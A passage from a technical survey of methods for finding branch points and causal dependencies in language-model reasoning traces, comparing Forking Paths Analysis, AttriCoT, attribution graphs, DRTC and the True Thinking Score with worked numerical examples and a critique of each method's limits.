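The same example shows that Forking Paths Analysis can miss rare branches. It considers only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, so the hazard it measures at any position is either zero or at least 5%. If every position had one dangerous alternative with a probability of 1%, the measured survival after 150 tokens would be 1, but the true figure would be 0.22. An auditor looking for rare but harmful branches would need a lower cutoff and would therefore have to sample more candidates.

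Survival differs from the share of reruns that would end in the same answer, though the two are easy to confuse. A failure means only that the answer distribution has moved past the threshold, so the model may still reach the original answer. A real rerun also departs from the original text at the first token that differs, however harmless, and then continues through untested positions. Survival can only fall as a trace gets longer. Ten positions with a 15% hazard each are enough to reduce it to 0.20, whatever happens in the rest of the text.

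### What the GPT-3.5 experiments found

Bigelow and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, which predates today's reasoning models. They asked it to think step by step and analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still the clearest illustration of both tests.

In one trace, the question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer in the rollouts up to the 34th token. At that token the model wrote "Mia", the start of the name Mia Sara, and the answer distribution immediately collapsed onto her. Mia Sara was born on June 19, 1967. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the distribution would have been completely different. The model later placed Mia Sara in a film she was not in, but this second error had no effect because the answer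 was already settled.

So the observed trace did not end in the model's most common answer. Greedy decoding does not always lead to the most likely answer, so an analyst who studies one greedy trace because it seems the most typical may be looking at an unusual outcome.

Some forks occurred in less obvious places. On a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to the correct option, 8.9 m/s², and then gave 9.8. For the first digit of that answer, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. In an arithmetic problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by". Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely at the start.

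| Task | What the model had to do | Traces with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve word problems with answer options | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve word problems without options | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
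| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

These survival figures use an L2 distance threshold of 0.6. With two possible answers, that equals a shift of about 42 percentage points.

CoinFlip and LastLetter show the contrast most clearly. No CoinFlip trace had a change point, yet mean survival was only 0.20. LastLetter had the most change points and a higher mean survival of 0.30. If the two tests measured the same thing, tasks with more change points should have lower survival. Across the seven tasks, the correlation is instead about +0.14, though seven points are too few to support a conclusion. Bigelow and colleagues also compared individual traces and found almost no correlation between the number of change points and final survival. They take this to mean that the tests identify different forking tokens.

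A CoinFlip trace can have a flat answer distribution and still contain many forks. If an alternative has a 5% probability and would move the answer by 42 points, it contributes only about two points to o(t), which is too small for the change-point model to detect. Twenty or thirty such positions would still make survival low.

However, the correlation compares totals for whole traces, so it cannot show whether the tests pick out the same tokens. They agree in the Mia Sara trace, where survival drops sharply at the token that the change-point model flags. A large change point should produce a high hazard at the same position, because the alternatives there must be both likely and different. Noise could also explain a correlation near zero. The double weighting of rollouts may have made individual candidates look more different than they are, which would lower survival even in a task as easy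 as CoinFlip. Trace length may also matter, since survival falls with length.

LastLetter's 63% needs similar care because many of its traces stay uncertain until the model writes the final answer, when the distribution collapses. Like step 5 in the earlier five-step example, these change points are uninformative about the reasoning.

Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether change points are simply improbable tokens. They found only a very weak relation, in the opposite direction, and many strong change points were at highly probable tokens. A greedy trace is a poor test of this idea, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The high probabilities are also suspicious, since a nearly certain token cannot change the answer distribution much, so the detected position may sometimes be one token late, for example at "Sara" instead of "Mia".

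### How much of the movement is noise

A realised shift is the difference between two estimates, so it carries the sampling error of both. With S rollouts from each of two prefixes, sampled independently, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ V₁(1 − V₁)/S + V₂(1 − V₂)/S ]

where V₁ and V₂ are the probabilities of the observed answer before and after the step. When both are near 0.5, the standard error is 12.9 percentage points with 30 rollouts and 7.1 with 100. When both are near 0.9, it is 7.7 and 4.2 points.

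Thirty rollouts per prefix are therefore enough to detect a collapse like the one at "Mia" but not a shift of ten points. Near V = 0.5, chance would produce a shift of 25 points or more at about one position in 20, or about ten false alarms in a 200-token trace. Reducing the standard error of each shift to two points would take 1,250 rollouts per prefix.

In their original work, Bigelow and colleagues noticed that using 10 to 20 rollouts gave about as many change points as using 30, and suggested that the method could run with half the compute. But they drew the smaller samples from the same 30 rollouts, which makes agreement more likely. The number of change points could also match even if they fell at different tokens.

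*Forking Fast*, from August 2026, examines the noise directly. Its main data come from two eight-billion-parameter models answering 100 multiple-choice questions from a reduced version of MMLU. The researchers resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token. They resampled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes much longer traces, at every sentence. They collected 200 rollouts for each candidate, 1.77 billion tokens in all, and up to 1,000 per candidate for two questions.

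They divided the rollouts for those two questions into separate groups and measured how much the groups' answer distributions differed. If only random sampling caused the variation, the square-root rule for sampling error predicts a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot of difference against group size. The measured slope was −0.49, and the differences were within 2% of those from simulated random draws.

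With enough rollouts, much of the small movement from token to token disappeared, and the jagged curves became smooth except at a few real forks. In 2024, by contrast, Bigelow and colleagues described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as far more chaotic than its confident final answers suggested.

### Smoothing between forks

If the answer distribution hardly changes over a stretch of text, rollouts from neighbouring positions estimate nearly the same distribution, so an analyst can pool them. *Forking Fast* does this in three stages. It first uses an algorithm to look for change points in the raw counts. Within each stretch between change points, it then combines counts from neighbouring positions, giving the nearest the most weight. Finally, it sets the pooling width and the sensitivity to change points by choosing the values that best predict held-out rollouts.

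Smoothing helps most when rollouts are scarce. For Llama with 30 rollouts at every token, it gave estimates about as accurate as 7.3 times as many raw rollouts, or roughly 220. With five rollouts the factor was 22, and with 100 it was only 1.6. For the reasoning model, which was sampled at every sentence, the factor with 30 rollouts was about three. An analyst can also save rollouts by skipping positions. Sampling 15 rollouts at every fourth token takes an eighth as many as sampling 30 at every token, and the researchers report only a small increase in error for savings on this scale.

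These figures are averages over all positions, most of which lie in flat stretches, so they can look good even when the method does badly at the forks. When the researchers pooled neighbours everywhere without searching for change points, they still got 93% to 96% of the average improvement. But in one DeepSeek trace, this version blurred a fork so badly that its total variation distance from the reference was 0.272, compared with 0.009 for the full method.

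Even the full method does not improve accuracy near the largest forks. The researchers defined a fork as a place where the distributions at neighbouring positions differ by more than a given total variation distance, and they measured accuracy within ten tokens of each one. Smoothing helped with a cutoff of 0.10. The advantage disappeared at 0.15, and at 0.20, which 21 questions reached, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data. This is probably because a misplaced boundary mixes in rollouts from the wrong side of the fork, and the resulting error grows with the size of the fork.

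Wide spacing between sampled positions causes a similar loss. With 30 rollouts per position, the error near forks rose from 0.067 when the researchers sampled every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. At wider spacings it stopped rising because the method was already missing the fork. A coarse first pass is therefore useful for locating a suspicious stretch, but the analyst then has to sample every position inside it.

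The method's error bars are of little use for detecting such failures. On the two questions used to develop the method, its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, and the researchers recommend using the point estimates alone.

Smoothing also does not help with survival analysis, the part of the problem that takes more compute. It improves o(t), the series in which change points appear, but survival analysis needs o(t, w) for each separate candidate. An alternative at one position usually has no counterpart at the next whose rollouts could be reused, so an analyst looking for branches the model did not take still has to sample each one separately.

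It is not clear how far these results extend beyond short multiple-choice problems and small models. According to the paper, an autonomous language-model agent produced the research and the first draft under human direction. The code is public, so others can check the results. The work also uncovered a bug that could affect anyone repeating it. A standard library for change-point detection could silently replace the user's error measure with its own default, which changed the results considerably.

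### Entropy as a cheap substitute

Calculating the entropy of the next token takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the necessary probabilities as it writes. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote on competition mathematics problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

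Low entropy is a reliable reason to skip a position. When entropy is below 0.01, all the alternative tokens together have at most about 0.13% of the probability, so the written token can hardly change the answer distribution. In a model like this one, an analyst could skip resampling at half the tokens and miss almost no change points. Skipping these positions is less safe when the concern is a rare and harmful alternative.

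High entropy is much weaker evidence, since average branching cannot exceed entropy but can be far below it. The researchers' cutoff also excludes many plausible forks. A choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% has an entropy of about 0.67, right at the cutoff. At 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20. Even if the 5% token reversed the answer, a search restricted to the top fifth would skip this position, while Forking Paths Analysis would include it.

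The researchers supported their use of the word "forks" with two kinds of experiment. In the first, they changed the sampling temperature separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens hurt the model's mathematics scores more than lowering it for the low-entropy ones. Raising it for the low-entropy tokens could make the output nonsensical, while raising it for the high-entropy tokens did much less harm.

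In the second experiment, they trained models by reinforcement learning using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, the 8B model did about as well, and a 32B model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% worked badly. These results are useful for developers, but there is a simpler reason to expect some of them. A token that the model writes with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the training update, whether or not the answer depends on it.

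Both experiments concern high-entropy tokens as a group. The researchers did not continue the trace from individual alternative tokens and count the resulting answers, so their results can't establish which of these tokens are branch points.

### Searching for pivotal tokens

Pivotal token search uses rollouts, but it is designed to avoid running them on stretches of a solution where the chance of success barely changes. Its developers wanted pairs of better and worse tokens for training a model, so they needed a quick way to find where a solution's chance of success rose or fell.

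The search first estimates V for the correct answer at the start and end of a solution. If the two values differ by more than a chosen amount, it splits the text in two, estimates V at the split and repeats the comparison for each half. It stops searching a stretch when the values at its two ends are close or when it reaches a single token. For a text of 1,024 tokens with one large jump in V, about ten splits would be enough if each one halved the text, instead of a separate estimate at every token.

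The search can miss shifts that cancel out. If V rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and later returns to 0.5 within the same stretch, the two ends match and the search skips that stretch. Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, so this could happen regularly in long traces. Sampling error also limits the search. If the analyst looks for gaps of 0.2 with 30 rollouts per estimate, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors when V is near 0.5, and a wrong decision early in the search can discard half the text.

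More importantly, pivotal token search follows the written text, so it measures only the shifts that occur in that text. In the earlier five-step trace, it would find the choice of method at step 1 but miss the unexpressed doubt at step 3. It finds change points with less compute than survival analysis but cannot replace it.

### Reading forks from the hidden state

Predicting the answer distribution from the network's activations, without any rollouts, would save the most computation. In the workshop paper *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. They first ran Forking Paths Analysis on ten mathematics questions. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple model that computes weighted sums of the activations at each token, to predict o(t).

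The probe might have relied only on the content of the text, which any capable model could represent. To test this, another probe was trained on the activations of Gemma-2 2B Instruct as it processed the same words. At the eighth layer, the KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the available information therefore seems to be in the text, but Llama's activations may add something about what Llama is likely to do. Gemma is smaller, though, so part of the gap could come from a poorer representation of the text.

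A more serious limitation is that Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out token positions and do not describe a test on held-out questions. Answer distributions change little between forks, so a probe can do well at one position because it was trained on neighbouring ones. Predicting the forks in a new trace is harder, and that is the task that would save an analyst money. Training the probe also requires the expensive rollouts it is meant to replace.

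In a second experiment, the researchers tried to push the model towards a chosen answer. They calculated the difference between the average activations for 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that did not. They then added this difference to the model's activations, starting at various points in the trace, and sampled ten continuations from each point. In the trace they describe in most detail, the push often worked until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, where the answer distribution collapsed onto "3% loss". After that, the push almost never worked.

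Pushing the model toward a chosen answer tended to work better at positions where that answer was already more probable (R = 0.57 on logarithmic scales), which accounts for about a third of the variation. The experiment covered only four questions, and ten continuations give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Pushing the model also requires many more rollouts than a probe does, so it is a poor shortcut. The experiment still provides some evidence that a collapse in the answer distribution reflects a change inside the model, and that the model is harder to redirect afterwards.

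*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that, in artificial grammars, path-finding tasks and ordinary text, models' internal states retained information about correct continuations that the models did not use. This makes it more plausible that a probe could detect branches that never appear in the trace.

A probe for o(t) would still describe only the text as written. To look for the missing branches, an analyst could append each plausible alternative to the prefix and apply the probe to the network's new state. This would take one pass through the network per alternative instead of 30 rollouts, which would make it practical to lower the 5% cutoff. Zur and colleagues did not test their probes this way, so to confirm any fork a probe predicted, an analyst would for now have to sample from it.

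## Finding what the observed answer was built from

An analyst can measure dependence by hiding or altering part of the written trace. This takes much less compute than finding branch points, which requires sampling new continuations. One forward pass, a single run of the network over a finished text, gives the probability of every token in that text. Testing each sentence of a 100-sentence trace takes about 100 forward passes, whereas drawing 100 rollouts at each sentence means generating 10,000 continuations.

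### Why attention weights are not enough

Looking at the model's attention, without hiding any text, takes even less compute. At every token, a language model gathers information from earlier tokens through components called attention heads. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that sum to one, then passes on the weighted average of the vectors those tokens supply, called values. A sentence with a large weight may not be a cause of what follows.

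A small calculation shows why that can be wrong. Suppose a head attends to three earlier sentences, each value is a single number, and the next token is either "19" or "20". The natural log of the odds of "19" is twice the head's output. With the weights and values in the table below, the output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.0, so "19" has a probability of 88%. To mask a sentence, the analyst sets its weight to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one.

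| Sentence | Weight | Value | Output when masked | Probability of "19" when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 | 76% |
| C | 0.1 | −2 | 1.33 | 94% |

Sentence A receives most of the attention, but masking it changes nothing, because its value equals the weighted average of the other two. Sentence C receives only a tenth of the attention, yet it makes the written token less likely. A further problem in a real model, which has many heads in many layers, is that later text can get the same information through another head or from an intervening sentence that already carries it.

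Bogdan and colleagues studied attention of this kind in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads. They averaged each head's attention weights by sentence and calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrated on a few sentences, and the researchers called these receiver heads. They measured the concentration with kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest. The same heads tended to stand out in both halves of the problem set (r = 0.67). Receiver heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to calculations.

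Receiver heads seem to matter for reasoning. On 32 mathematics problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27.7% when the researchers switched off the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37.3% when they switched off 512 other heads in the same layers. When they switched off 256 heads instead, the gap between the two conditions was about four points, well within the uncertainty.

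However, this experiment tests the heads, not the sentences they attend to. Switching off a head removes everything it does, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that any particular sentence influenced an answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights do not measure causation, and that a sentence's position in the trace confounds its receiver-head score. The evidence that these heads are specific to reasoning models is mixed. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the Qwen reasoning model as in its base model, but the researchers found no such difference with a Llama model.

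### Hiding one sentence from the rest

To test causation directly, Bogdan and colleagues stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, without changing the text of the trace. At each later token, they measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without this block, then average the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence produces a matrix with one number for each pair of earlier and later sentences. The analyst needs the model's weights and the ability to change its attention.

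Because the words stay in place, the method measures the direct effect of one sentence on another. Suppose sentence 5 calculates a number, sentence 8 repeats it and sentence 12 uses it. When the analyst masks sentence 5, the number is still visible in sentence 8, so sentence 12 may barely change. A low score between sentences 5 and 12 would then mean only that sentence 12 could be generated without direct access to sentence 5, not that the calculation was irrelevant.

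The researchers applied the method to a trace about how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. The correct answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, which would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The model first proposed 20 bits, then decided at sentence 12 to check this. It converted the number to decimal, got 419,430, and worked out that this needs 19 bits.

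The strongest links in the matrix connect the steps in the model's correction. Sentence 12 affects sentence 43, where the model notices that its two answers conflict. Sentence 43 affects sentence 65, where the model returns to the conflict, and sentence 12 also affects sentence 66, which explains the mistake about leading zeros. Other links connect the decimal result in sentence 32 with the decision to verify it in sentence 46 and the confirmation in sentence 59. These links make sense, but they come from one trace, and the researchers chose which ones to include in their explanation. They call the pattern a tentative circuit.

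Averaging logarithms can also hide an important link. Suppose a later sentence has two tokens, a number and a filler word. When the analyst masks an earlier step, the number changes a great deal (a divergence of 1) and the filler word hardly changes (0.0001). The average divergence is about 0.5, but the average natural log is −4.6. Another sentence, whose two tokens each have a divergence of 0.02, has a much lower average divergence but a higher average log, −3.9. The log score therefore ranks the second sentence above the first, even though only the first contains a token that clearly depends on the masked step.

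### Fitting a model to the written text

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an ICML workshop paper by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), measures the effect on the written words themselves. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, the trace and the answer into units, which can be sentences or other segments the analyst chooses. The analyst deletes one unit at a time, runs the model over the remaining text and records the average log probability per token of every later unit.

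AttriCoT then fits a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on earlier ones. For each output unit t, the equation is

average log probability of unit t = γ + Σ αₛ I(xₛ) + Σ βᵣ I(yᵣ) + error

Here xₛ is a unit of the prompt, yᵣ is an earlier unit of the output, and I is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if the analyst has deleted it. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores. If "So the area is 49" has an average log probability of −0.2 in the full text and −1.4 without "The side is 7 cm", the earlier sentence has a score of 1.2.

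The default version deletes each unit exactly once, so there is one measurement for every coefficient, plus the measurement for the full text. Unless the analyst adds the optional penalty on large coefficients, a unit's fitted score is only the log probability with the unit present minus the log probability without it. Deleting units one at a time can't show how the steps combine, though the term "structural causal model" may suggest that the method has found this.

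With S units in the prompt and T in the output, the default version needs S + T forward passes, plus one for the full text if its probabilities are not already available. These passes score every output unit, because one pass covers all the text after a deletion. Wei and colleagues call the method black-box because it does not use the network's internal states. It does need the probabilities of text that the analyst supplies, so it does not work with a chat service that returns only words.

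To evaluate the scores, the researchers ranked the earlier units for each output unit, deleted the highest-ranked ones together, and measured how far the log probability of the output unit fell. They repeated this with more deletions, up to 20% of the earlier units, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the highest-ranked units mattered more to the output. They tested four open reasoning models on five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles.

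AttriCoT did better than attention suppression in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles, where the two were practically equal. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, AttriCoT's advantage ranged from 3% to 19%, depending on the model. For that comparison, the researchers used the better of two versions of attention suppression, the one that averages the divergences without taking logarithms. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse.

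The comparison favours AttriCoT, though, because the evaluation deletes units and measures the fall in log probability, which is also how AttriCoT produces its scores. Attention suppression measures changes across the whole distribution, including tokens that the model did not write. In the table of three sentences, the KL divergence is positive for both B and C, but masking B makes the written token less likely and masking C makes it more likely. AttriCoT keeps this difference in sign. Its better results therefore show that it predicts well how deletions affect the written text, but they don't show which steps determined the final answer.

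Wei and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute, removing attention in only one layer and estimating the effect from there. On GSM8K, even the best layers produced areas about a third to a half the size of AttriCoT's. This is further evidence that attention in one part of a network is a poor substitute for testing the whole network.

In the full scores, the prompt strongly influenced the first output units. Its influence then fell and usually peaked again between 50% and 80% of the way through the output. The researchers suggest that models return to the question when they check an answer, but they have not yet tested this explanation.

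### Tracing influence back to the prompt

A matrix of direct effects can still miss a sentence whose influence passes through several intermediate steps. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) therefore trace influence along chains. They start with any method that scores how much earlier sentences affect a later one. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to one. This produces a graph in which every link runs from an earlier sentence to a later one.

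Suppose a problem has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes a calculation followed by an answer. The calculation takes 0.8 of its influence from P1 and 0.2 from P2. The answer takes 0.6 from the calculation, 0.1 directly from P1 and 0.3 directly from P2. The total influence of P1 on the answer is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and that of P2 is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. A method that counted only direct influence would rank P2 above P1. For longer traces, Walker and Ewetz add up all the paths with matrix algebra. If A is the matrix of direct influences and I the identity matrix, the total is

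A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

They tested this on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with five ways of scoring the direct links. For one test, they inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." into school mathematics problems. A good attribution had to give each genuine sentence between half and one and a half times an equal share. The graph gave better coverage than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. When the scores came from replacing sentences with end-of-text markers, the graph raised coverage for the smallest Llama model from 0.237 to 0.420.

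This measure assumes that the model uses all the sentences of a problem about equally, which nobody has established. Walker and Ewetz also ran a deletion test, in which they removed the highest-ranked prompt sentences first and tracked the probability of the original output. The graph did better in all 40 comparisons on the mathematics problems, by an average of 16%. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the model should have solved the problem.

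The graph simplifies influence. Setting negative scores to zero discards cases where an earlier sentence made the written text less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative scores made the totals unstable. Rescaling also removes information about strength. If hiding one sentence lowers a later sentence's log probability by 2.0 and hiding another lowers it by 1.0, their shares are 67% and 33%. The shares are the same if the reductions are 0.02 and 0.01, even though the later sentence hardly depends on either. An analyst should therefore keep the raw scores alongside the graph.

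### Masking only where the model is uncertain

Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, looks for earlier text that influenced a few uncertain moments in the trace. The method divides the trace into chunks of 16 tokens and gives every token position an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = entropy + (1 − margin) + 0.5 × shift

The margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and the shift is how much the model's predictions just before the position differ from those just after it. The analyst selects the eight highest-scoring positions that are not too close together, which Chang calls pivots.

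At each pivot, the analyst blocks attention from that one position to one earlier chunk and recalculates the next-token distribution. The words, and the attention at all other positions, stay the same. A chunk's final score combines the results from all the pivots:

DRTC(i) = Σ uₖ wₖᵢ δₖᵢ, with k running from 1 to K

- K is the number of pivots, normally eight.
- uₖ is the weight of pivot k. It is larger for more uncertain positions, and the weights sum to one.
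- wₖᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the contribution of chunk i if masking it barely weakens the most likely token at pivot k.
- δₖᵢ measures whether chunk i moved the prediction at pivot k in the same direction as the trace as a whole.

To calculate δ, Chang lists the log probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each pivot. The direction of the trace, g, is the change in this list from the first pivot to the last, scaled to length one. The effect of a chunk is the normal list minus the list with the chunk masked, and δ is the inner product of that effect with g, rescaled within each pivot before it enters the sum. The score is positive if the chunk pushed the model along the direction of the trace and negative if it pushed the other way.

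It is unclear whether g captures the direction of the reasoning. The model may have been choosing between "so" and "then" at the first pivot and between two names for a variable at the last, and the difference between those distributions may have nothing to do with the solution. The inner product also includes every token in the vocabulary, however unlikely. A rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million can contribute as much as a rise from 5% to 50%, because both are tenfold.

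Masking at one position also leaves an indirect route open. Tokens between the chunk and the pivot may already carry information from the chunk, and the pivot can still attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues' masking blocks this route because it applies to all later tokens. DRTC may therefore give a low score to a chunk whose information those intermediate tokens already carry.

For his main control, Chang replaced the span hidden at each pivot with a random span of the same length and kept the pivots unchanged. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 500 competition problems from MATH, the original spans had a larger average effect along g in 355 cases (71%). The median gap was 0.409 (95% confidence interval 0.354 to 0.453). A gap this consistent is very unlikely to be chance, but distance could account for some of it. Chunks next to the one containing a pivot had two to three times the average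 score of chunks at least five places away. The random spans came from anywhere in the trace, so the original spans would have had an advantage if they tended to be closer to their pivots. Chang argues that spans matched for distance rule this out, but the procedure he describes matches only length.

The case studies also call for caution because the trace's opening chunk, with phrases such as "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem", ranked first or second by size of score in four of them. In the problem about 66666, it ranked above the rule that a base-16 digit has four binary digits. Such phrases probably influence how the model writes, but they explain little about how it solved the problem.

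Chang states that "steering need not imply answer changes". DRTC measures predictions at the pivots and does not test whether masking a chunk would change the answer. An analyst can use it to choose passages to examine, but needs another test to show whether those passages affected the answer.

### Changing the numbers in a step

The True Thinking Score measures a reasoning step's effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) make small random changes to the numbers in a step, leaving its grammar and most of its meaning intact. They then cut off the trace after that step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace. The analyst needs the probability of that answer but not the network's internal states. Because the later steps are missing, the method forces an answer and doesn't test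 how the original trace continued.

They make the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all of those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the model needed the step. It is the confidence with the original step minus the confidence with the altered step when the earlier text is intact. S is the same difference when the earlier text is altered, and measures whether the step is enough to lead the model to the answer with less support.

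The second comparison helps when a trace contains the same result twice. Suppose a model calculates an answer and later confirms it. If the earlier calculation is left intact, changing the number in the confirmation reduces the model's confidence only from 95% to 93%, so N is 0.02. If the earlier numbers are altered, the model's confidence is 70% with the original confirmation and 10% with the altered one, so S is 0.60. The score is 0.31, whereas judging by N alone, the model would seem to have ignored the confirmation. However, a high S means only that the model could have used the confirmation if the earlier text had been wrong. In the observed trace, it may have used only the first calculation.

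Most steps received low scores. For a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, the mean was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues also tested larger open models on MATH and classed steps scoring 0.005 or less as decorative. These made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, after the researchers changed the earlier numbers, the model gave a wrong answer despite a correct check in the trace.

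"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. Early in a long solution, the model may be unable to give the right answer whether or not the researchers alter the step. If its confidence in that answer is 1% either way, the step scores zero, even if the rest of the solution depends on it. Zhao and colleagues did find higher scores later in the trace, as we would expect if this were happening. The method also suits calculations better than plans or doubts, which may contain no numbers to change.

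A pruning experiment gives the scores some practical support. The researchers removed steps from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and asked the model to answer using what remained. It kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they removed the highest-scoring steps. They also trained a smaller model on pruned traces. They report that this shortened its reasoning on MATH by 66% at the same accuracy, but their table shows a drop from 732 tokens to 488, or 33%.

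The methods differ as follows:

| Method | What the analyst alters | What stays fixed | What the analyst measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention suppression (Bogdan and colleagues) | Attention to one sentence from all later tokens | All the words | Changes in predictions for later tokens | Model weights |
| AttriCoT (Wei and colleagues) | One deleted unit | All other units | Log probability of later units | Token probabilities for supplied text |
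| Attribution graph (Walker and Ewetz) | Usually one replaced sentence | The other sentences | Shares of influence, traced back to the prompt | Token probabilities, or weights for some scoring methods |
| DRTC (Chang) | Attention from one pivot to one chunk | All the words and all other attention | Direction of the change in prediction at the pivot | Model weights |
| True Thinking Score (Zhao and colleagues) | Numbers in one step | Earlier steps, either intact or altered | Confidence in the answer, without the later steps | Probability of the answer |

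### How the scores can mislead

Hiding part of a trace creates an input unlike anything in the model's training, which Bogdan and colleagues list as a limitation of their masking. Deletion can leave similar gaps, such as a "therefore" with nothing before it. The model may then become less certain because the text is strange, not because a particular fact is missing. Signs of this are that hiding even an empty remark disturbs much of the later text, or that masking, deletion and replacement produce very different rankings of the trace's parts. Changing numbers avoids the gaps but can introduce contradictions.

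Walker and Ewetz's results partly test whether strange input affects the scores. One of their scoring methods replaces sentences with end-of-text markers, while another, ReAGent, replaces them with plausible text from a separate language model. In the test with unrelated sentences, the plausible text gave slightly better coverage in all eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.05, so strange input seems to have had little effect on coverage. The plausible text was still off-policy because it came from another model.

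Repeated facts cause a different error. Suppose a trace states the side length of a square twice and then calculates the area. Deleting either statement might reduce the log probability of the calculation by just 0.01, while deleting both reduces it by 2. AttriCoT's equation would predict a reduction of 0.02 for deleting both, because it only adds the separate effects. An analyst can recognize this problem when a group of steps have low individual scores but a large effect when hidden together.

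Testing pairs helps only if the analyst chooses the right ones. Wei and colleagues tried a version of AttriCoT that adds as many random pairs as there are units. With 100 units, this version would test about 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs. It improved the results only slightly, and its equation still had no term for combinations. An analyst could work more efficiently by searching the trace for repeated numbers and claims, then hiding every copy of one at once.

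High scores for neighbouring text can reflect nearness instead of reasoning. A sentence often reuses words from the one before it, so hiding the earlier sentence makes the later wording less likely even if the argument doesn't depend on the hidden sentence. Scores that fall steadily with distance, whatever the sentences contain, suggest this is happening. The analyst can compare each link with the average for other pairs at the same distance. In the trace about 66666, the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 is harder to attribute to nearness because 53 sentences lie between them.

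An analyst may also mistake a correct high score for a sign that the trace could have gone elsewhere. This mistake is easy to make with the predetermined calculation in the earlier five-step example. The prompt is a clearer example, because AttriCoT can assign large scores to the question's sentences, which are the same in every run. To check whether a high-scoring step within the trace was also predetermined, the analyst can resample from just before it and see whether almost every rollout contains it.

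## Testing a step by taking it away

Masking and deletion leave the later text in place, so they measure how much that existing text depends on a step. An analyst can instead discard the step and everything after it, then see what answer the model reaches without it. The crudest way is to stop the model there and make it answer immediately. A better test lets the model write a different sentence and continue reasoning. A stricter version also excludes continuations in which the removed idea reappears.

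### Forcing an answer

Forced answering is the oldest of these tests. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied it to a 175-billion-parameter chat model that answered multiple-choice questions after thinking step by step. The model predates today's reasoning models, and its traces averaged only four sentences. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, starting with no sentences, and asked the model for its answer each time. They then counted how often this answer matched the one given after the full trace. They reasoned that if the answer had stopped changing, the model must have written the rest of the trace after the conclusion was inevitable, and they call this post-hoc reasoning.

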